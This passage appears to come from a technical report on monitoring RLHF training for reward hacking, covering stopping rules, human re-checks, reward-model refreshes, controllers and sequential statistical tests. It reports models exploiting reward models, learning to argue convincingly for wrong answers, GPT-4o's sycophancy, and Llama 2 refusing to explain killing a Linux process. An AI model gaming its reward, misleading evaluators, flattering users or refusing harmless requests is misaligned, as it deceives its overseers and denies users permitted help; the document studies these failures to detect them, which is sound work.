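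Tests may also give conflicting evidence about the direction of drift. Lambert notes that preference training can improve a model's conversation while making it worse at mathematics and programming. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, chose a checkpoint that scored higher in mathematics, programming and reasoning over others that did best on judged conversations. Whether the drift between two such checkpoints was beneficial depends on what the developer wanted from the model.

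### EvalStop and the rule of two falls

A developer who trusts a downstream test still has to decide how large a fall in the score should count as a warning. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping an RLHF run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score, however small. The system evaluates each run at regular intervals and resets the count whenever the score doesn't fall. When it stops a run, it keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors, which many customers share, to other jobs.

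Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator. Each test had 200 training jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs, and they repeated it with five random seeds. They built 60% of the RLHF runs to be "hacking" runs, whose evaluation scores peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the other 40%, scores rose until the end, apart from random noise. The stopping rules had no information about which runs were hacking runs.

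| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvalStop: two successive falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The rule based on training loss did badly because Zhang and colleagues made the loss level off at about the same point in runs with and without hacking, so it was almost useless for telling them apart.

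The false alarm rates in the table are lower than the rates for healthy RLHF runs alone. A rule that stops every RLHF run stops all the healthy ones, so its rate should be 100%, but the table gives 64.5%. That figure makes sense if the healthy group also includes the other training jobs on the platform, which the rule never stops. If so, EvalStop stopped about 2.3% of the healthy RLHF runs, which is still very low.

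Zhang and colleagues varied several of the simulator's settings. Noise in the evaluation score had the largest effect on accuracy:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

Hacking runs fell between 0.10 and 0.30 from their peak on the same scale, so noise of 0.12 could hide a small decline. Zhang and colleagues consider noise up to 0.05 realistic for language model benchmarks. Precision was 89.1% when 20% of the RLHF runs were hacking and 99.4% when 80% were.

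Stopping after a single fall would have ended 127 jobs per test, although only about 92 were hacking, so roughly half of the healthy RLHF runs would have stopped early. Waiting for four falls would have ended only two jobs, because few runs had that many evaluations left after the peak. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the second fall usually can't occur until the run is 75% complete. Evaluating every 5% saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, compared with 9.9% at the usual interval and 0.7% at every 30%.

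These rates come from a simulation in which every harmful run rises, peaks and declines, and the evaluation score measures true quality with only random noise. A rule based on detecting a decline should do well under those conditions. EvalStop would never stop a run in which the evaluation shared an error with the reward model, so that both scores rose while quality fell, and the simulation included no such runs.

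The healthy runs were also unusually easy to recognise because their scores kept rising, whereas many real runs level off. If quality is flat and the noise in each evaluation is independent, six evaluations will include two successive falls about 52% of the time (371 of the 720 possible orders), however small the noise. Stopping a flat run does little damage, but the alarm would not mean that quality had fallen.

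Zhang and colleagues say the most important missing test is to apply the rule to records of real training runs. They also expect more false alarms when noise persists from one checkpoint to the next.

### Asking people again

Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous check, in which crowdworkers compare answers from policy snapshots taken throughout training. The comparisons show directly whether people prefer the later answers, and the developer can compare the result with the change in proxy reward. Bai and colleagues did some of this while gathering data for their next reward model, by giving crowdworkers several snapshots at once. They also used the second reward model because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

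Fresh human comparisons remove errors that arose because the reward model learned from a limited set of examples, but not errors that labellers make themselves. If labellers prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, the reward model will learn that preference, the policy will exploit it, and new labellers will approve of the result.

RLHF can make a model's errors harder for people to detect. tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Judge Adversarial Failures* (2026) summarises a study in which people evaluated models' answers from before and after RLHF. On a question-answering task, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF. On programming tasks, 90% of evaluators made more errors. The evaluators were misled more often even though they spent longer on the trained models' answers. The models had learned to select or invent evidence and to argue more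 consistently for wrong answers, though nobody intended this.

An approval rate can rise even if the policy's accuracy doesn't. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones, both before and after training. If they accept 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, overall approval rises from about 61% to 73%.

Having many voters doesn't solve this problem. Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes for the better of two answers. According to Lambert, the ranked model was an experimental version tuned for those voters, and its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The version Meta released placed far lower when the site later ranked it.

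The results of human evaluation also depend on who the judges are. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model that Bai and colleagues trained agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Experts who look up the facts would share fewer errors with a reward model than the crowdworkers who labelled its data would.

### Llama 2 and GPT-4o

Two companies have described using checks like these on widely used models. Meta's *Llama 2* paper shows the distribution of reward scores moving upward over successive versions of its chat model, as the lowest-scoring answers became rarer. Meta was wary of Goodhart's law, so it also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings broadly agreed with the reward models. It then scored the answers with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. Meta saw no divergence and suggested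 that regular updates during the project may have helped prevent it.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said each change "had looked beneficial individually" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*).

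| | Llama 2 | GPT-4o update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic check | A second reward model trained on public data showed no divergence | Offline evaluations generally looked good |
| Human check | Annotators' ratings broadly agreed with the reward models | Most of the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it |
| Dissent before release | None reported from these checks | Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off |
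| Result | Meta released the model | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |

The GPT-4o checks shared a weakness, although they looked independent of one another. Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, notes that OpenAI's user trials recorded engagement time and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward came from the same kind of rating, so the trials tested whether users would approve of a model that OpenAI had trained partly to win their approval. The essay *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that optimising for either engagement time or ratings will produce sycophancy.

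Both measures also captured immediate reactions. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys a flattering answer today may regret acting on it next month, but neither a rating nor a short trial would record that regret.

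The offline evaluations didn't share the ratings' bias, but as Lambert notes, none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers picked up a sign of trouble. They talked with the model at length and could notice things nobody had told them to measure. OpenAI released the model anyway because the other results were good.

The Llama 2 checks were more independent in one respect, because the second reward model had learned from other people's labels on other prompts. Their agreement is reassuring about the qualities the annotators rated. But Meta saw no divergence, so the agreement doesn't show that the checks would have caught a harmful run. The checks also didn't prevent every problem. Lambert shows the released model refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), citing harm to "any other living being".

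Adding checks helps much less when they fail for the same reason. If three checks each miss 20% of harmful runs and their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.8%. If they all miss the same runs, they still miss 20% together. For GPT-4o, another trial that counted thumbs-up ratings would have added almost nothing, even with far more users. A small test could have been more useful, such as comparing the model's praise for the same essay when it is presented as the user's own work and as a stranger's. This test doesn't depend on whether users like the answer, but someone would have to suspect flattery before thinking to run it.

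## What should follow an alarm, and what do wrong alarms cost?

People usually have to respond to a drift alarm before they know whether the policy has become better or worse. The table lists the main responses, and the last column gives the downside of each if the run was improving.

| Response | When it suits | Cost if the drift was beneficial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read samples of the answers | Nobody knows yet what has changed | A few hours of someone's time |
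| Return to an earlier checkpoint | An independent check shows that quality peaked and then fell | All the improvement since that checkpoint |
| Refresh the reward model | The scorer misjudges the policy's current answers | New labels or computing time |
| Tighten the constraint on the policy | The policy is changing faster than the developer can check it | Slower learning, and perhaps a worse final policy |

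### Reading samples and penalising bad habits

Reading the policy's answers is the natural first step because what the developer finds helps them choose among the other responses to an alarm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Dynalize that automates this reading without pausing training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward. If it finds a habit in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a description. A second language model then checks every new answer for the listed habits, and each one it finds lowers the answer's reward by 0.5.

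They trained policies for 200 steps to write counselling replies and short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A human reader would quickly notice both patterns. The table shows scores on separate benchmarks.

| | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
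| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But another judge, Kimi-K3, also gave the Dynalize policy a higher score at step 200, 4.06 to 3.54.

A mistaken penalty does less harm than a mistaken rollback, because the policy loses one useful behaviour and keeps the rest of what it has learned. The method can only penalise behaviours that the policy already shows.

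### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Going back to an earlier checkpoint works if the developer knows when quality peaked. The developer can't tell this from proxy reward, which often keeps rising after the peak. EvalStop uses a separate evaluation score to choose which checkpoint to keep. Developers also routinely choose a checkpoint when they release a model. *Rufus-Air*, for example, is the checkpoint from iteration 29 of its RLHF run.

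If the developer resumes training from the earlier checkpoint without changing anything, the same reward model will probably push the policy towards the same exploit. After a rollback, the developer therefore has to either end the run or make another change before resuming, such as improving the reward model.

### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

The most direct way to improve the reward model is to collect comparisons of the policy's current answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. Each round had three steps:

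1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in most experiments, on the comparisons.
3. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

They measured both rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran each variant with eight random seeds, except one, which they ran with four.

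In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference model, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the reference model each time kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest comparisons, or an equal-sized sample from all rounds, worked less well. Part of the advantage must come from quantity, since the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. But using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so it also matters which policy wrote the answers. The evidence for this is limited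 because that variant had only four runs, fewer than the others.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the small reward models, this was no better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

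### Why an overoptimised policy is hard to recover

A developer who refreshes the reward model must also decide which policy to start the next round from. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. When each round restarted from the reference model, with comparisons sampled the same way, the policy improved in every round.

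Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. When a policy nearly always writes the same thing, even a good reward model has few different answers to score.

They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policy parameters. Gold reward rose steadily on average, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

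The researchers trained these small models for a fixed number of steps without stopping early, so a policy caught soon after its peak may be easier to repair. If a policy has already collapsed, the results favour restarting from the reference model, which wastes the earlier training but avoids its damage.

### Comparing whole distributions of reward

Two reward models can give similar average scores but disagree about the highest-scoring answers, which have a large influence on training. To detect this, Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold reward. They first rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because adding a constant or changing the units doesn't alter which policy scores higher. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

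MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2 · E[k(p, g)]

Here p and p′ are proxy scores and g and g′ are gold scores, all drawn at random, and E denotes an average. The function k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If k has a width of one standard deviation, it is 0.61 for scores one standard deviation apart and 0.01 for scores three standard deviations apart. If the two distributions are the same, proxy scores are on average as close to gold scores as to each other, and the MMD is zero.

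In each round, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, rising fastest in the first round. The reward distributions moved apart late in training, even in later rounds where the averages were close.

The MMD doesn't depend on which score belongs to which answer. It is zero if both sets of rescaled scores have the same histogram, even when the proxy ranks the answers in the opposite order to the gold reward. It also requires gold rewards for the policy's current answers. A developer who had those during a live run could check whether their average was rising, so the MMD is more useful for research than for monitoring.

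### Refitting to the current policy without new labels

Off-policy corrected reward modelling is Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's method for refitting a reward model with its original labels. Ackermann and colleagues show that once the policy has changed, a reward model too simple to match human preferences exactly is generally statistically inconsistent, meaning that it settles on the wrong parameters for the new answers however much of the old data it uses.

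For example, suppose people prefer medium-length answers to short and long ones, which they like equally, but the reward model's score can only be a linear function of length. The table shows how often the old and new policies write each kind of answer.

| | Old policy | New policy | New share divided by old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 50% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 45% | 45% | 1 |
| Long | 5% | 50% | 10 |

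Among the old policy's answers, comparisons between short and medium answers are ten times as common as those between medium and long ones, so the best-fitting straight line slopes upwards and the reward model learns that longer is better. For the new policy's answers, the best-fitting line slopes downwards. Collecting a million more comparisons from the old policy would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

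Importance weighting corrects this by counting each old comparison according to how likely the new policy is to produce the same pair. For answers a and b to one prompt, the weight is

w = π(a) · π(b) / (π_ref(a) · π_ref(b))

In the example, a short–medium pair gets a weight of 0.1 and a medium–long pair gets 10, so the refitted line slopes down. The labels are still valid because people's choice between two answers doesn't depend on how often a policy produces them.

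The drawback is that a few comparisons can dominate the result. About 45 of 1,000 old pairs would compare a medium answer with a long one, but they would carry 45% of the total weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight is ten times larger, the developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

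Weights for real answers can be far more extreme, because each one is the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens. So the researchers limited the weights in the language experiments and raised them to the power 0.001. With these settings, a pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write still keeps about 99% of its normal weight.

The table shows how often the policies' answers scored higher than the dataset's reference answers under the gold reward. The corrected runs trained the reward model three times, once before reinforcement learning and twice during it.

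| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B, summaries (average of three runs) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The correction added 19% to the running time of the Pythia 1B summarisation experiment. At each refit, the researchers also made the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with the moving reference, and 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without refitting the reward model. Because the weights were nearly equal, some of the remaining gain may come from retraining itself rather than the weighting.

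Like R2M, the method collects no new human judgements, so it can't correct mistakes in the original labels.

### New exploits after a refresh

Even training a reward model on known exploits may only shift the policy to other exploits. Baldo and colleagues paired counselling replies that showed the habits Dynalize had found with high-scoring replies that didn't. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model. A policy trained against it also improved and then declined, mostly because of different habits. Accuracy on the test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% with the original model to 78.6% with the new one, so it didn't reveal the problem in either case.

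This was a limited test of refreshing the reward model, because the old model helped choose the "good" replies. Fresh human comparisons could have corrected more of its errors.

A repaired reward can also fail if training runs longer than it did during the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that new policies got worse with much longer training in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, although longer training helped in a pandemic simulation. A refresh is therefore a reason to restart the independent checks.

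### Tightening or moving the constraint

A stronger KL penalty is easy to apply but restricts useful and harmful changes alike. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the penalty slows training and limits how much the policy can learn. If the drift was beneficial, a stronger penalty may move the policy back towards worse answers.

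Moving the reference model to the current policy lets the total distance grow while limiting each new stage of training. In the off-policy experiments, tuning the penalty's strength also improved PPO, but less than the full method, which both moved the reference and refitted the reward model. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the researchers reset both the reference model and the optimiser's stored state when scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply or KL divergence suddenly jumped. This restored stability and allowed further improvement. Such a reset suits a policy that is still good but has become difficult to train. If the policy is already exploiting the reward model, moving the reference makes the exploit the new baseline, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it.

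Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose penalising the size of the gradient instead of the distance from a reference policy. The gradient measures how much the average reward changes with small changes in the policy's parameters. They argue that exploits often occupy narrow peaks, where a slight change in an answer causes a large change in score. In one mathematics run scored by a language model, the gradient grew as true reward collapsed, and penalising the gradient prevented the collapse. Their theory doesn't cover broad errors, such as a reward model that favours length in every answer.

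### An automatic controller

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that responds automatically to its own drift measure. Its reward comes from a fixed preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions, which roughly correspond to qualities such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and the system measures how much they differ along each dimension.

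Let αᵢ be dimension i's share of the total variance now, and αᵢ⁰ its share at the start. The drift measure is

D = Σ αᵢ · ln(αᵢ / αᵢ⁰)

Suppose the three shares start equal and then become 70%, 15% and 15%. D is then 0.28, above the threshold of 0.2. The controller multiplies each dimension's weight by √(αᵢ⁰/αᵢ) and rescales the weights to average 1. The first dimension's weight falls from 1 to 0.56, and the other two rise to 1.22. The controller also multiplies the KL penalty's strength by 1.5, up to a ceiling of 0.20. Once D returns to the threshold or below, the weights and the penalty gradually return to normal.

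The table shows the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The controller appears to prevent a large late decline, though performance was two points lower with it in the second epoch. However, the reported drift doesn't fully explain the benefit. Without the controller, D was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, too low to trigger any action. D may have briefly passed 0.2 during training, or the two runs may have differed for another reason.

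If the measure is wrong, the controller can do harm. A policy that is learning to be more accurate may produce answers that differ mainly in accuracy, and the controller would then reduce the reward for accuracy. If an error in the preference model affects all three dimensions equally, the shares may not change, and the controller then won't act. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the controller also can't protect a quality that the preference model doesn't represent.

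A completed exploit could even make the controller adjust the weight in the wrong direction. If all eight answers become equally wordy, wordiness accounts for a smaller share of the variance, so the controller would treat it as neglected and increase its weight.

The effects of a wrong alarm also outlast the alarm itself. Eight consecutive alarms raise the KL penalty from its normal strength of 0.01 to its ceiling. The penalty then falls by 1% per update, so it takes about 300 updates to return to normal.

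*IR³* (2026) proposes a controller that targets hacking more directly. It estimates how much of the policy's reward comes from hacking, strengthens a penalty while this exceeds a ceiling, and relaxes the penalty afterwards. The controller depends on an accurate estimate. If it counts a useful behaviour as hacking, the penalty will keep rising until the policy stops producing that behaviour.

### Early and late alarms

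Umer and colleagues also varied the controller's threshold, which shows what happens when it acts too early or too late. These are the win rates after three epochs.

| Threshold | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 52.4% |
| 0.10 | 55.2% |
| 0.20 | 56.5% |
| 0.40 | 55.6% |
| No controller | 52.8% |

After three epochs, the policy did slightly worse with the lowest threshold than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that the controller kept correcting changes that were part of normal learning. By the fifth epoch, the run without a controller was 8.7 points behind the run with the default threshold, more than twice the gap after three epochs.

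The harm from a late alarm also depends on which checkpoints the developer has saved. In the story-writing run without Dynalize, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 at the best checkpoint to 54.8 at step 200. If the developer has the best checkpoint and can identify it, the late alarm wastes only the computing time since that checkpoint. The results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that if the developer continues from the damaged policy instead, even a better reward model may not repair it.

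The damage from alarms that fire too early is less visible. When a developer stops a healthy run, nobody sees the policy it would have produced, so the lost improvement isn't recorded. A developer who counts only the harmful runs the alarm missed will tend to set the threshold too low.

The balance can be written as a simple rule. Let G be the quality lost by intervening in a healthy run, and L the quality lost by leaving a harmful run alone. If p is the probability that the flagged run is harmful, intervening is worthwhile when

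p > G / (G + L)

If G is 2 points and L is 8, the developer should intervene when the probability of harm exceeds 20%. If saved checkpoints reduce L to 1 point, the threshold rises to 67%. G is close to zero for reading a sample of answers, so even a weak alarm can justify doing that.

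## What evidence would justify a threshold?

To apply this rule, a developer needs p, the probability that a flagged run is harmful. This probability depends on the alarm's recall, its false alarm rate and how common harmful runs are. Statisticians who monitor deployed models, such as image classifiers, have made the most progress on false alarms, with tests that let the user set a limit on them in advance.

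### Testing for a rise in error

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a model makes more errors than it used to, and ignore any other change. The user chooses a loss, which is a number within fixed limits that measures how bad each prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The model's average loss is its risk. The user also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest rise in risk that isn't worth an alarm. The test has three steps:

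1. Use labelled examples from before the model went into service to calculate U, an upper confidence bound on its original risk.
2. As new labelled examples arrive, update L, a lower confidence bound on its risk in service.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L exceeds U + ε.

If the true risk never rises by more than ε, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the user sets, for example to 5%. This guarantee holds however often the user checks and whatever form the shift takes, but it requires a bounded loss, independent observations and true labels for at least some of the new examples.

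Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm, although people would arguably find this the mildest distortion. They also added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. An older method they tried, which tests for any change in distribution, responded similarly to slow benign drift and slow harmful drift.

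For a policy in training, the loss could be 1 when a person prefers the reference model's answer and 0 when they prefer the policy's. The test can use this loss because it is bounded, but every label requires a human judgement.

### Replacing labels with estimates

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, remove the need for new labels by training a second model to estimate the first model's error on each case. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off, and flag every case whose estimated error is above it. After that, the test relies on a simple inequality:

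share of high-error cases ≥ share flagged − share wrongly flagged

The share flagged is easy to count, but counting the wrong flags requires labels, so the test uses the share of wrong flags from the original labelled data. The limit on false alarms therefore holds only if wrong flags don't become more common later.

For example, suppose the estimator originally flagged 8% of all cases, including 1% that it flagged wrongly, so at least 7% had a high error. If it later flags 15%, the test still subtracts 1% for wrong flags and gives a new minimum of 14%. But if wrong flags have risen to 8% of all cases, the true figure could still be 7%, and an alarm would be false.

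Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets, including ones on house prices and bicycle hire. It caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 data were applied to data from other states and later years, the method caught 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

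The limit on false alarms assumes that wrong flags won't rise substantially after a shift. The argument for this is that wrong flags would do so only if the shift specifically targeted the rare cases that look like errors but aren't. This is reasonable for house prices, because nothing in the housing market selects for an estimator's mistakes, but training against a reward model does select for that model's mistakes. If the estimator treats unfamiliar answers as errors, as an outlier detector does, it will wrongly flag more answers when the policy learns a better style, which breaks the assumption. If the estimator shares the reward model's errors, the policy will learn bad answers that the estimator doesn't flag. The assumption and the limit on false alarms then hold, but the test misses the harm.

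### Correcting a judge with a few labels

A compromise is to have a language model judge many answers and people grade a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label like this:

estimated risk = judge's error count on the large sample + (people's count − judge's count) on the small sample

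Suppose a judge marks 10% of 1,500 answers as bad. On another 100 answers, people mark 18% as bad and the judge marks 9%. The corrected estimate of the share of bad answers is 10 + (18 − 9) = 19%. This estimate is right on average over repeated samples, however poor the judge is, because the small sample measures the judge's bias. The method uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and keeps the same kind of limit on false alarms.

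Both samples must be drawn at random from the current answers, so old comparisons can't be used. In the experiments, every step had one true label and 15 from a model. In one experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its true risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test using only true labels raised one at about step 530. Better judges gave earlier alarms. With the method's adaptive setting, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1. These tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so allowing only 5% would have required more data.

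Of the three methods, this one best suits a policy that is optimising a score. If the policy learns to fool the judge, the gap between the judge and people widens, and the correction grows with it. The estimate also becomes noisier, so the method can give the judge's labels less weight. If the judge is useless, that weight falls towards zero and only the human labels count. The method can't correct errors in the human labels, which matters if the policy has learned to persuade people that wrong answers are right.

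### Repeated checks

A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone uses it. If a developer makes 20 independent checks during a healthy run, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Stricter rules have the same problem when they run at every step. By default, rlwatch warns when KL divergence is more than three standard deviations above its recent average. If healthy fluctuations were independent and normally distributed, only 0.135% of steps would trigger a warning, but a healthy run of 1,000 steps would have a 74% chance of at least one.

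Checks within one run usually overlap, which lowers the total but doesn't remove the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stable process and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as the data grew to 1,000 observations. The bound had a 10% error rate for a single check, but the share of simulations in which it had failed at least once quickly passed 10%. With their sequential bound, that share stayed within 10%.

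The developer could instead divide the 5% among the checks. With 20 checks at 0.25% each, the total can't exceed 5%. But the developer would have to plan the number of checks, and each check would be less sensitive than necessary because this method doesn't account for the overlap. In the simulations, the corrected bounds were looser than the sequential one.

### A running bet on human comparisons

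A test based on betting shows how a developer could monitor a whole run without this problem. People compare the policy's answers with the reference model's, and the developer keeps an imaginary sum of money that starts at 1:

- When the policy loses a comparison, multiply the wealth by 1.2.
- When the policy wins, multiply it by 0.8.
- When the wealth reaches 20, raise an alarm.

Suppose the policy is exactly as good as the reference model, so it loses half the comparisons. The average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so on average the bet breaks even, or loses money if the policy is better. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the entire run, even if the developer checks after every comparison.

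If the policy loses 60% of comparisons, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020

per comparison. The alarm requires a rise of ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 150 comparisons on average. The number varies a lot. Half of such policies would trigger the alarm within roughly 115 comparisons, but one in ten would take more than 300.

The size of the bet determines which declines the test finds quickly. The table gives the approximate average number of comparisons before an alarm.

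| Share of comparisons the policy loses | Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 | Multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | No upward trend | 600 |
| 60% | 150 | 200 |
| 70% | 50 | 85 |

A developer who cares about small declines should make smaller bets, and has to choose the size before seeing the results.

Early success can delay detection of later harm. If the policy wins 60% of its first 200 comparisons, the wealth typically falls to about five millionths. If the policy then starts to lose 60%, the alarm takes about 750 more comparisons to sound. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas has a similar weakness when data keep changing, because it tracks the average risk since monitoring began.

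One remedy is to start a new test at regular points and raise an alarm when any of the tests reaches the alarm level. The guarantee then changes from a limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm to a minimum average wait before one. With a new betting test at every checkpoint and an alarm level of 20, the average wait is at least 20 checkpoints. Raising the level to 500 increases the minimum to 500 checkpoints, but roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed to detect a policy that loses 60% of them.

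The betting test assumes that people's choices reflect true quality, that they can't tell which model wrote which answer, and that nobody picks the prompts after seeing the results. It makes no assumptions about the reward model or the kind of drift.

### Base rates

The share of an alarm's warnings that are correct depends on how common harmful runs are, as well as on the alarm's recall and false alarm rate. In the simulations by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, EvalStop had 99.3% recall and a 1.5% false alarm rate, while the training-loss rule had 38.3% recall and a 24.7% false alarm rate, but most of the simulated RLHF runs were harmful.

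Suppose instead that 50 of a developer's 1,000 runs are harmful. EvalStop would flag about 50 of them, along with 14 of the 950 healthy runs, so about 78% of its alarms would be correct. The training-loss rule would flag 19 harmful runs and 235 healthy ones, so about 7.5% of its alarms would be correct.

| Share of runs that are harmful | Correct alarms, EvalStop's rates | Correct alarms, training-loss rule's rates |
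| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 78% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 94% | 28% |
| 50% | 99% | 61% |

Small differences in the false alarm rate matter when harm is rare. The simulated mix of jobs suggests that EvalStop's false alarm rate for healthy RLHF runs alone may be closer to 2.3%. If so, the share of alarms that are correct at a 5% base rate of harm drops from 78% to 69%.

The base rate also determines when an alarm is worth acting on. Let b be the share of runs that are harmful, and let G and L be the costs of a wrong intervention and a missed harmful run, as before. Intervening after an alarm is worthwhile when

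recall / false alarm rate > (G / L) × (1 − b) / b

With b = 5%, G = 2 and L = 8, the right-hand side is 4.75. The ratio is about 66 for EvalStop and 1.6 for the training-loss rule. At these values, a developer should act on EvalStop's alarms and ignore the training-loss rule's, provided the simulated rates hold in real training.

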